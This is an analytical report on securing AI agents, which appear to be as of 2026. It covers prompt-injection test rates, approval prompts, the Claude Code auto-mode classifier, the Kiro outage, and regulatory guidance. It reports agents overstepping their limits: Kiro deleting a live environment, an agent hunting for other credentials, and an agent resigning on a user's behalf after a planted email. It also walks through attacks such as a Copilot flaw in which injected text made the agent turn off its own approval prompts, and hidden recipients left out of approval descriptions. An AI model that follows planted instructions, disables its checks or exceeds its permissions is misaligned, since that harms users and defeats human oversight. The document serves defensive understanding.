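| July 2026 | The same 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

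The rows don't form a trend, so comparisons within a row are more useful. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did worse in 2026 than Claude had in the original pilot, almost certainly because the attacks had become stronger. Safeguards roughly halved the attacks' success rate in August 2025 and cut it by more than four-fifths in the November test. In July 2026, they cut the rate against Opus 4.8 from nearly a third of attempts to one attempt in 1,290.

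Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 attributes this protection to two layers in auto mode, the technical name for "Automatically approve". An attack has to get past both the first layer, which inspects incoming pages for planted instructions, and the second, which checks Claude's actions before they run. Cowork inspects incoming pages even when auto mode is off, but neither 2026 card gives a browser result for that layer alone. Somebody who chooses "Skip all approvals" therefore can't rely on the near-zero figures. Neither card measures how well a person does in manual mode.

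The cards also report the number of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Without safeguards, the count was 81 of 129 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Opus 5. This count matters more if an attacker can keep trying, because one success may be enough.

Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 reports no failures for auto mode in 110 scenarios, but this result should be read with some caution. Anthropic's testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how auto mode would hold up against attacks adapted to Fable 5.1. The sample was also fairly small. If auto mode failed in 1% of similar scenarios, a test of this size would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding no failures.

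The model named on the card also didn't handle every request, because Anthropic passes a request to an older model when a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk. Of the 29 attacks that succeeded without safeguards, 21 were against these older models. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low in severity. It has released newer models since September.

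### How exposure adds up

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". If an agent meets 100 hostile pages and each independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. For *n* hostile pages with a success rate of *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

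| Success rate per hostile page | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages | 1,000 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

Most web pages are harmless. If one page in 10,000 were hostile, an agent would encounter about 100 hostile pages in a million visits. But an agent that reads email can encounter hostile text much more often, because anyone who knows the email address can send it.

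Real attacks are not independent, because they often rely on the same weakness, and a model that recognises one trick will probably recognise copies of it. In a wider test of prompt injection by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and 100 attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

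The browser test of Fable 5.1 shows the same clustering. The 29 successful attacks fell in 10 of the 110 scenarios, whereas independent attempts with the same overall success rate would have succeeded in about 26. Some scenarios were much easier to exploit than others, and a real attacker would look for those.

The formula can therefore overstate the danger to someone whose agent keeps meeting copies of an attack it resists, and understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure. It is also of little use for estimating harm to users as a group. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 people and has a 1% success rate, the average number of victims is ten whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the recipients' agents share a weakness, most such emails might succeed against nobody and an occasional one might succeed against hundreds.

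### OpenAI's browsers after Atlas

OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Its agent could work in a "logged out mode", without the user's account credentials. OpenAI also added Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user left the tab. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions.

Logging out cuts off the agent's access to the user's accounts, but other risks remain. Fortune (2025) reported a demonstration in which the agent clicked a button that secretly replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link. The user might later paste that link into a browser where they were logged in.

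OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attack found by a model that OpenAI had trained to search for weaknesses in Atlas. The model could try an attack on a simulated agent, study the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before using it. In this attack, a planted email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks but concluded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The National Cyber Security Centre had reached much the same view in its post that month.

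OpenAI then added Lockdown Mode, a stricter option for people at high risk of attack. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* explains that it disables certain tools that an attacker could use to get data out. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but the user loses the use of those tools.

Atlas no longer exists as a separate product. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Its functions moved to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, a cloud browser on OpenAI's computers and a Chrome extension. The first two keep their own cookies and don't use the logins in the user's Chrome profile. The nearest equivalent of logged-out mode is now to use one of these two browsers without signing in to any websites.

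When OpenAI introduced the cloud browser in July, it handled only public websites, but by August it could also sign in. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that users type their passwords into a secure form, which the model can't see, after another model has checked the page for signs of phishing. The login then lasts for future tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. Notebookcheck pointed out that a manipulated agent needs only this open session, so the password is not the main problem.

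By default, the cloud browser needs the user's approval before it visits a new website. The user can switch to "Auto approve", which requires approval only for addresses that seem unsafe, or "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. Bookings, payments and other consequential actions need a separate confirmation. The cloud browser can keep working after the user has closed the computer, so it relies on these approvals rather than on someone watching, which Watch Mode required.

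The Codex Chrome extension is the closest to Claude's because it uses accounts already logged in to the user's Chrome profile. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the Codex app's own browser for public pages and the extension for sites such as Gmail or Salesforce. The agent asks for permission on each new site unless the user turns on "always allow browser content", which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk". It always asks before reading the browsing history, which can include internal company addresses and activity from the user's other devices.

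### Sites, confirmations and profiles

Suppose the support company's office manager asks a browser agent to compare courier prices. The manager's everyday browser profile is logged in to company mail, the payroll service and the help desk, where the manager is an administrator. One comparison page contains a planted instruction to copy customers' addresses from the help desk into a form on that page.

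If the agent has to ask about each new site, it will request access to the help desk, and the manager can see that the help desk has nothing to do with courier prices. If the manager has allowed all sites, the agent can open the help desk without asking. Research can involve dozens of unfamiliar websites, so allowing all sites spares the manager many prompts. This is reasonable in a browser with no logged-in accounts, where the agent has little to steal.

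Site permissions protect the user much less if the hostile text arrives on a site the agent is supposed to use. The fake request to delete mail and the planted resignation letter were both in the user's inbox. Anyone who wanted help with email would have had to allow the mail site, so only a limit on what the agent could do there would have stopped the harm.

Confirmations can provide that limit. A user who had asked for an out-of-office reply would be surprised by a request to approve sending a resignation letter, and could refuse. Confirmations can also help when the flaw is in the software around the model. Travis Media's *Claude for Chrome* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a flaw in Claude's extension that was still unpatched in mid-July. The flaw let forged tasks reach Claude, but users who had approvals on still saw a confirmation screen.

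Without confirmations, a long task such as filling in 60 nearly identical forms can run while the user does something else. People who see too many prompts also often approve them without reading. For most such tasks, Claude's "Automatically approve" is nearly as convenient as "Skip all approvals" and keeps both safety layers running. Anthropic says it uses more of the subscriber's allowance, but that seems worth it. For tasks involving messages, money or important files, Anthropic suggests watching closely or returning to manual approval.

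The choice of profile matters most, because it limits the damage when the model and the user both make a mistake. A new Chrome profile starts without the everyday profile's logins. If the manager runs the price comparison there, the agent can follow the planted instruction only as far as the help desk's login page. Anthropic recommends a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking, healthcare or government services.

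A separate profile also keeps Claude from accidentally capturing private pages, such as a payroll page open in another profile. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation.

The new profile is less convenient because the agent can't use tabs the manager already has open, and the manager has to sign in again wherever the task needs an account. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* found that OpenAI's cloud browser works best with simple login systems, so some sites will take more effort. Saved sessions make the next task easier, but they also give the agent standing access to those accounts. If the manager gradually signs the new profile in to everything, it becomes as dangerous as the old one.

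A price comparison doesn't require an account, but for regular help-desk work, the company could sign the agent's profile in to only a restricted account, such as support-drafter. The website then enforces restrictions that an ordinary employee's session lacks.

Email is the hardest case, because the agent can't answer someone's mail without reading it. Anthropic advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data or on sites containing other people's personal information. That would rule out most inboxes, although drafting email replies was one of Anthropic's own early uses of the extension. A user who accepts the risk can still limit it by using a browser profile logged in only to email, asking the agent for drafts, and keeping the confirmation before sending. The mailbox that receives password-reset links for other accounts should stay out of that profile,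 because an agent that can open those links may be able to get into those accounts.

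## Approval prompts and automatic approval in coding agents

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and installs packages all day, so it could ask its user for approval dozens or hundreds of times, while a browser agent filling in a form may need only a few confirmations. An approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop a mistake only if the user reads it. Some of the best evidence on whether users read these prompts comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic has published figures on how users answer them and on the automatic check that now replaces most of them. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when it runs without interruption, so its comparisons should be read with some caution.

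### From asking every time to skipping every prompt

A permission mode determines which actions Claude Code takes without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six.

| Mode | What goes ahead without a prompt | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work and unfamiliar code |
| `acceptEdits` | Also edits and common file commands inside the project | Code the user will review afterwards |
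| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that an automatic check allows | Studying code before changing it |
| Auto | Whatever the automatic check allows | Long tasks |
| `dontAsk` | Only actions approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest | Unattended scripts |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything, with no check | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

The name `acceptEdits` is slightly misleading, because the file commands it allows include deletion.

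Manual mode was the default in Claude Code until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's later documentation, recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on almost every account. Someone who installs Claude Code today and keeps the default settings is therefore usually using automatic approval.

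Users can add rules to any mode. An ask rule forces a prompt for a particular action and a deny rule blocks it, even in `bypassPermissions`. A deny rule is more reliable than an instruction in the conversation. The automatic check applies an instruction such as "don't push", but Claude Code can lose that instruction when it condenses a long conversation. Summer Yue's email agent lost its instruction to wait in the same way.

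### What an organisation can lock

A company can send managed settings to its employees' computers, and with a few exceptions, users and projects can't override them. Anthropic's example removes `bypassPermissions`, stops Claude from reading certain files that hold secrets, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules that employees wrote. Administrators can also remove auto mode. In June 2026, GitHub gave administrators a similar way to stop Copilot users from skipping prompts (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

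Administrators can easily think they have locked more settings than they have. If a company delivers one policy from Anthropic's servers and another in a file on each laptop, Claude Code by default applies the server policy and ignores most of the file without a warning, so a deny rule that exists only in the file has no effect. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read the laptop's file. The `/status` command shows which policy is in force.

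### How people answer prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts when they see too many.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts concern harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is more informative. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The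 refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. People may read more carefully when their own code or a customer's database is at risk, so 13.6% could be too low for real work. The test environment is a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, since it was just as artificial at the start.

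Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approves some commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines.

Experience makes people more willing to do without prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, with no manual approvals at all, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

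Anthropic suggests that experienced users now supervise the agent by watching it work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but few of the common reasons for interrupting had much to do with danger. In 32% of cases users were adding technical context or correcting Claude, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also has to come in time, and the PocketOS deletion took only seconds.

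A sandbox can reduce prompts without relying on anyone's attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because sandboxed commands don't each need approval. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

### The classifier that replaces most prompts

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier decides whether many of Claude's actions may go ahead. Reading files and editing most of those in the project skip it. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through these steps:

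1. A fast filter answers yes or no, and blocks the action if in doubt.
2. If the filter blocks it, the classifier reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision.
3. If the action is still blocked, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files Claude has read, which keeps instructions planted in them away from it. A separate scan covers that material, as in Claude's browser extension.

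Anthropic designed the classifier mainly for agents that overreach while trying to help. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. The PocketOS agent did something very similar.

In March, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached.

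In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and Claude might overwrite the code's shared history to do it. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, to clear a block on such an action, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch Claude may overwrite.

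### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the classifier performs as it did on Anthropic's ordinary and overreaching actions.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| Total | 48 | 9,952 | 10,000 |

The fast filter alone would have blocked about 850 harmless actions. The second step removes about 800 of those false alarms but misses roughly one more of the ten harmful actions. With both steps, only one block in six stops a harmful action, but 40 false alarms in 10,000 actions is a small burden, especially since Claude can often find another way.

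The estimate of two missed actions is much less certain than the estimate of 40 false alarms. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 actions. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or between one and three misses in this example. Anthropic also collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

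In later, larger tests, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers saw. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point over the classifier alone. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and a person who knows the project might contribute more in cases that depend on what the user meant.

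The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The classifier then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%, and also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Two of Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker evidence for the classifier. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and some may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. When the company Trajectory Labs tested Claude with planted instructions, no attack succeeded in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded in `bypassPermissions` without additional safeguards. The models therefore resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier.

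Anthropic accepts that the classifier is worse than carefully checking every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### An agent that could turn off its own prompts

An approval setting doesn't reliably protect the programmer if the agent can change it. In 2025, GitHub Copilot could write to files in a programmer's project without approval, including a file where a setting could turn off every prompt. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* showed that hostile text in source code or a web page could lead Copilot to change that setting. Copilot could then run commands on the programmer's computer without asking for approval.

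The researcher reported the flaw, now called CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August. At least two other people found it independently, and Microsoft was already tracking it. The flaw has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, or high, in its official record at MITRE, which runs the international list of software flaws. OpenClaw's settings tool had a similar weakness the following spring.

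Visual Studio Code, the editor many people use with Copilot, can now ask for approval before an agent edits sensitive files. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that this prompt may not prevent changes made by commands or other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it.

Claude Code treats its own settings as protected files, and the user's ordinary allow rules can't approve changes to them in advance. A downloaded project also can't switch a session to auto mode or `bypassPermissions`. But in auto mode the classifier usually decides whether Claude may edit a protected file, and in `bypassPermissions` nothing blocks the edit. Important rules are safer in managed settings, in a system folder that the agent's account can't change. Embrace The Red points out that programmers often run several agents in one project, so each agent also has to be kept away from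 the others' settings.

### What a person approves and what runs

Even when a user reads every prompt, the agent may do something other than what the user approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 patched flaws of this kind, 13 of them in OpenClaw and two each in Cursor and Claude Code. In 12, the approval had never covered what the program did. For example, Cursor could show a command without some of its arguments, and OpenClaw could run an approved command in a different folder. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script that the user had agreed to run.

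Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action recheck the approval when it acts, to confirm that the approval covers exactly that action and is still valid. In one test, agents using three leading models were asked to fix software bugs and publish the results, but the owner withdrew permission to publish just after each agent had read it. All 12 attempts went ahead on the live system without the recheck, and none did with it. In 11 of the cases with the recheck, the agent published to a test environment, for which it had separate permission.

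Telling the agent about the change helps, but less reliably. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without valid permission when nobody told it that something had changed, but only one when it received a notice. Smaller models often went ahead despite the notice.

The wording of the prompt can also mislead, especially if the agent writes it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an agent that a user has asked to email a report to a manager. An attacker has taken over the agent, which adds a hidden copy to an outside address and leaves this out of its description. In the paper's test, 15 language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when separate, trusted software listed the actual recipients.

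With the trusted version, the models caught 98% of the attacks in the study's wider set, up from 30%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. This result supports Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's explanations from its classifier. It is weaker evidence about people, because the study had no human participants.

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten systems for running agents. They were able to check eight for whether what ran could change after approval, and in four it could. They were able to check seven for a limit on how many approval requests an agent could make in one run, and none had one, so a manipulated agent could keep asking until a tired user agreed.

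### Prompts or hard limits

One response to this evidence is to rely on hard limits and ask people for approval less often. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic argues that safety depends on fixed limits on an agent's files, network and environment, and that prompts and the model's own safeguards are not enough. A sandbox is as effective on the thousandth command as on the first, and each unnecessary prompt it removes makes people slightly more likely to pay attention to the rest.

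GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot with several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which is now old, and found that even the most resistant model could be reliably tricked. The Stack quotes Stepankin's conclusion that it may eventually be possible to reduce confirmation prompts, but "for now, we need to carefully monitor the actions performed by the model".

The best argument for approval prompts is that permission limits block only actions that someone thought to forbid. The support agent's false refund promise and the PocketOS deletion both fell within the agents' permissions. In such cases, a person who knows the business may be the only check left. But a prompt can help only if the rules require one for that action; otherwise, the action goes ahead without anyone seeing it.

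Both sides would still ask a person about many of the same things. People who rely on hard limits need someone to decide when to loosen them, for instance by adding a domain or granting a stronger credential, and Anthropic would also have a person approve high-stakes changes to live systems. People who rely on prompts would also want approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, even within the agent's limits. The two sides disagree mostly about ordinary commands, where the evidence favours hard limits and a classifier because so few of the testers noticed a dangerous command among routine ones.

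If a coding agent requested approval only for irreversible actions, its user would see few prompts. Anthropic's February study estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls from its business customers were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 10,000 actions would produce about 80 prompts, which a person could plausibly read. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the calls, and the share would be much higher for an agent that mainly sends email.

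People also seem to think harder about plans than about single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, although some rejections probably mean only that the user wanted a different design. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole job, but it is harder to enforce. The first option on the plan approval menu normally starts auto mode, which lets Claude take steps the plan didn't mention.

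If the support company's programmers used Claude Code to maintain its website, the company could turn on the sandbox, remove `bypassPermissions` and let auto mode handle routine commands. It would want a person to approve each release to the live site. An ask rule in Claude Code could prompt for that approval, but such rules match a command as written, so the rule could miss a release command that Claude wrote differently. The company would do better to require approval in the release system, using a login the agent doesn't have, and to make each approval valid for one exact version of the code.

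## Amazon's Kiro outage and who is responsible

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let a coding agent change a live system without a second person's approval, and part of the service went down. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026. Amazon replied that user error in the access settings, not AI, caused it. The dispute raises the question of how the companies that make agents and the people who run them should share responsibility.

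### What happened to Cost Explorer

The agent was Kiro, which AWS sells to customers and uses itself. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

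Programmers often delete and rebuild test environments because nobody else depends on them. This environment ran AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending.

In its public reply, Amazon described an "extremely limited event" that affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of its two in mainland China, which makes the outage sound larger to a Chinese customer. Amazon called the interruption brief in its post but didn't say how long it lasted, so the figure of 13 hours depends on the newspaper's sources.

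Employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false" but did not deny that it had occurred. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### Amazon's explanation and its employees' accounts

An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role, or set of permissions, broader than expected. The spokesperson called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and added that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. Amazon also said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, and that it had no evidence that such tools made mistakes more common.

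The employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. In both outages, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

In both accounts, overly broad permissions were much of the cause. The accounts differ on whether one engineer's role was too broad by mistake or AWS routinely gave its agents too much access. Neither establishes whether Kiro asked before deleting the environment or whether someone had turned off its prompts.

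AWS afterwards introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered an agent's access as well as a person's. The new rule suggests a gap in AWS's own process, since an individual engineer can't make peer review mandatory. The Decoder thought the new safeguards were hard to reconcile with the claim of user error, but they are weak evidence against it because a company might also add a second reviewer after a purely human mistake.

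A similar argument followed in March, over outages on Amazon's retail site. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that a document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, but conceded that its systems had let a user error have a "broader impact than it should have". It also denied reports that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers using AI.

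In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, accuses Amazon of crediting AI when work goes well and blaming engineers when it goes badly. Quinn objects that Amazon defended its product more energetically than its staff, but does not think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon has unusually many outages.

At least one AWS team has since described a more careful arrangement. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the systems behind Kiro. One Sunday morning, it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer decided what to do. The agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put controls on the rest.

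### If a person could have done the same damage

Amazon argued that "the same issue" could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. If so, the role's permissions were too broad for any user, and narrower ones would have protected Cost Explorer from an engineer's mistake as well as from Kiro. That would also mean AWS could have prevented the outage without a better model. The same was true of the deletion at PocketOS.

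The agent may still have made a difference. Permissions determine what damage is possible, but its likelihood also depends on who or what is using them. An engineer with the same role might have looked for a smaller repair or checked whether customers were using the environment.

Even if agents and people are equally likely to make a mistake in any one change, an agent may cause more accidents because it makes more changes. Suppose one change in 100,000 to a live system is disastrous. An engineer who makes 20 changes a day would cause a disaster about every 5,000 working days, or 20 years. An agent that makes 500 changes a day would cause one about every 200 working days. Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes, but it didn't specify whether it was counting mistakes per change or per day, so agents could still be causing more accidents.

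The argument also doesn't show that the engineer deserves the blame. If the role was broader than expected, the engineer may not have known what it allowed. Somebody else may have created the role, and AWS let engineers use it with an agent. "User error" is an odd verdict because Amazon wrote the agent, ran it and employed the user, so the responsibility was Amazon's however the fault is divided between software and settings.

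### Who can prevent which failures

Most operators get their agents from someone else, so several parties may have been able to prevent a failure.

| Party | What it controls | What it can reasonably be expected to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model handles vague requests and planted instructions | Train and test the model for both, and publish the failure rates |
| Author of the agent software | Defaults, approval prompts and the sandbox | Choose safe defaults, explain what each looser setting exposes, and fix flaws quickly |
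| Package registry | Who can publish, and what stays available | Remove malware and impersonators, and warn people who installed them |
| Operator | Credentials, enabled packages, network access and approval settings | Fit all four to the job, and keep records of what the agent does |
| End user | The request, and often the last look at the result | Ask clearly, follow the operator's rules and report problems |

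The services an agent connects to also share some responsibility, since an operator can only use the kinds of token they issue. IMDA lists these services among the parties involved, as "tooling providers". Under its May 2026 framework, one organisation may have several roles, but the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does.

The framework also divides responsibility within a company. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data the agents can reach. Product teams build, test and monitor them, security teams set the minimum protections, and employees follow the rules and report faults. Under this division, an access role with overly broad permissions is unlikely to be one engineer's failure alone.

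In public statements, vendors often make customers responsible for the settings. AWS says users need to configure which actions Kiro can take. OpenClaw goes further in its policy and expects operators to inspect each plugin's code. Anthropic told Claude's users to watch for unexpected access to data, although no customer could have made the proxy change that fixed the leak in Cowork.

These are instructions and warnings, and a contract may divide the responsibilities differently. IMDA advises companies to clarify in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It also recommends asking suppliers for keys with limited permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. A company that can't get these should consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. A large customer may manage to negotiate such terms, but someone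 who installs an agent at home almost certainly can't.

### What governments advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the joint guidance that CISA and five partner agencies released in May. It covers mostly the same topics as Singapore's framework.

| Subject | The six agencies | Singapore's IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A separate identity for each agent, minimum permissions, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions | A unique identity tied to a responsible person or department, with time-limited permissions no greater than those of the person who grants them |
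| Third-party components | Trusted sources only, and an approved list of tools and versions that someone rechecks regularly | An allowlist of MCP servers, a sandbox for code, and disclosures from suppliers |
| Oversight | Approval before high-impact actions, under rules set by designers or operators and never by the agent | Approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and audits of how well people review them |

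One of the agencies' examples resembles the support company's situation. An organisation gives a ticket-handling agent broad access at start-up and adds a scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission checks it made earlier. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission for every request and separating the agents would have limited the damage.

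The agencies list system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that need a person's approval. That advice would have covered Kiro's deletion, but it appeared in May 2026, five months afterward. They also want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, which makes whoever designs the defaults partly responsible.

IMDA's rule that an agent should have no more access than the person it works for would not have prevented the December outage, because Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer. The framework's separate least-privilege requirement would have ruled out that access, since an agent repairing one fault rarely needs all of an engineer's permissions.

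The framework's case study of Dayos, which automates office software, shows how a company can apply that demand. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles on its own about 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include releases to live systems and changes to permissions.

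The two documents differ most on which tasks agents should do. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should first consider simpler ways to do the work. IMDA's examples include agents that prepare payrolls and analyse bank customers' wealth, with tight limits and human review. The agencies' limit is safer, but many companies already exceed it and will probably find IMDA's examples more useful.

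Neither document is law. The agencies state that their guidance is not legal advice and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. IMDA calls its framework a living document and asks for comments.

### What the law already requires

Operators have legal duties whether or not they follow this advice. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data, including data an agent can reach, with measures appropriate to the risk. If the support agent leaked customers' tickets, the company would normally have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company might also have to justify giving the agent access to all those tickets. The regulation generally doesn't cover purely personal use at home. Inside Global Tech, a law blog, reports that the French,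 British and Spanish data protection authorities have commented on agents.

An operator may also be liable for negligence. In common-law countries, a claimant usually has to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable loss. A warning from staff that an outage was "entirely foreseeable" could matter, and so could official guidance the operator had ignored. But courts are often reluctant to compensate people for lost business alone, so customers of a failed service may have to rely on their contracts.

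Blaming the software is unlikely to work as a defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Courts don't have to follow that decision, but the support company could face a similar claim if its agent promised a refund and an employee sent the draft without reading it.

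The EU's AI Act will add specific duties for operators of high-risk systems, whom it calls deployers. They will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while one that repairs a billing dashboard normally would not. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment was in force.

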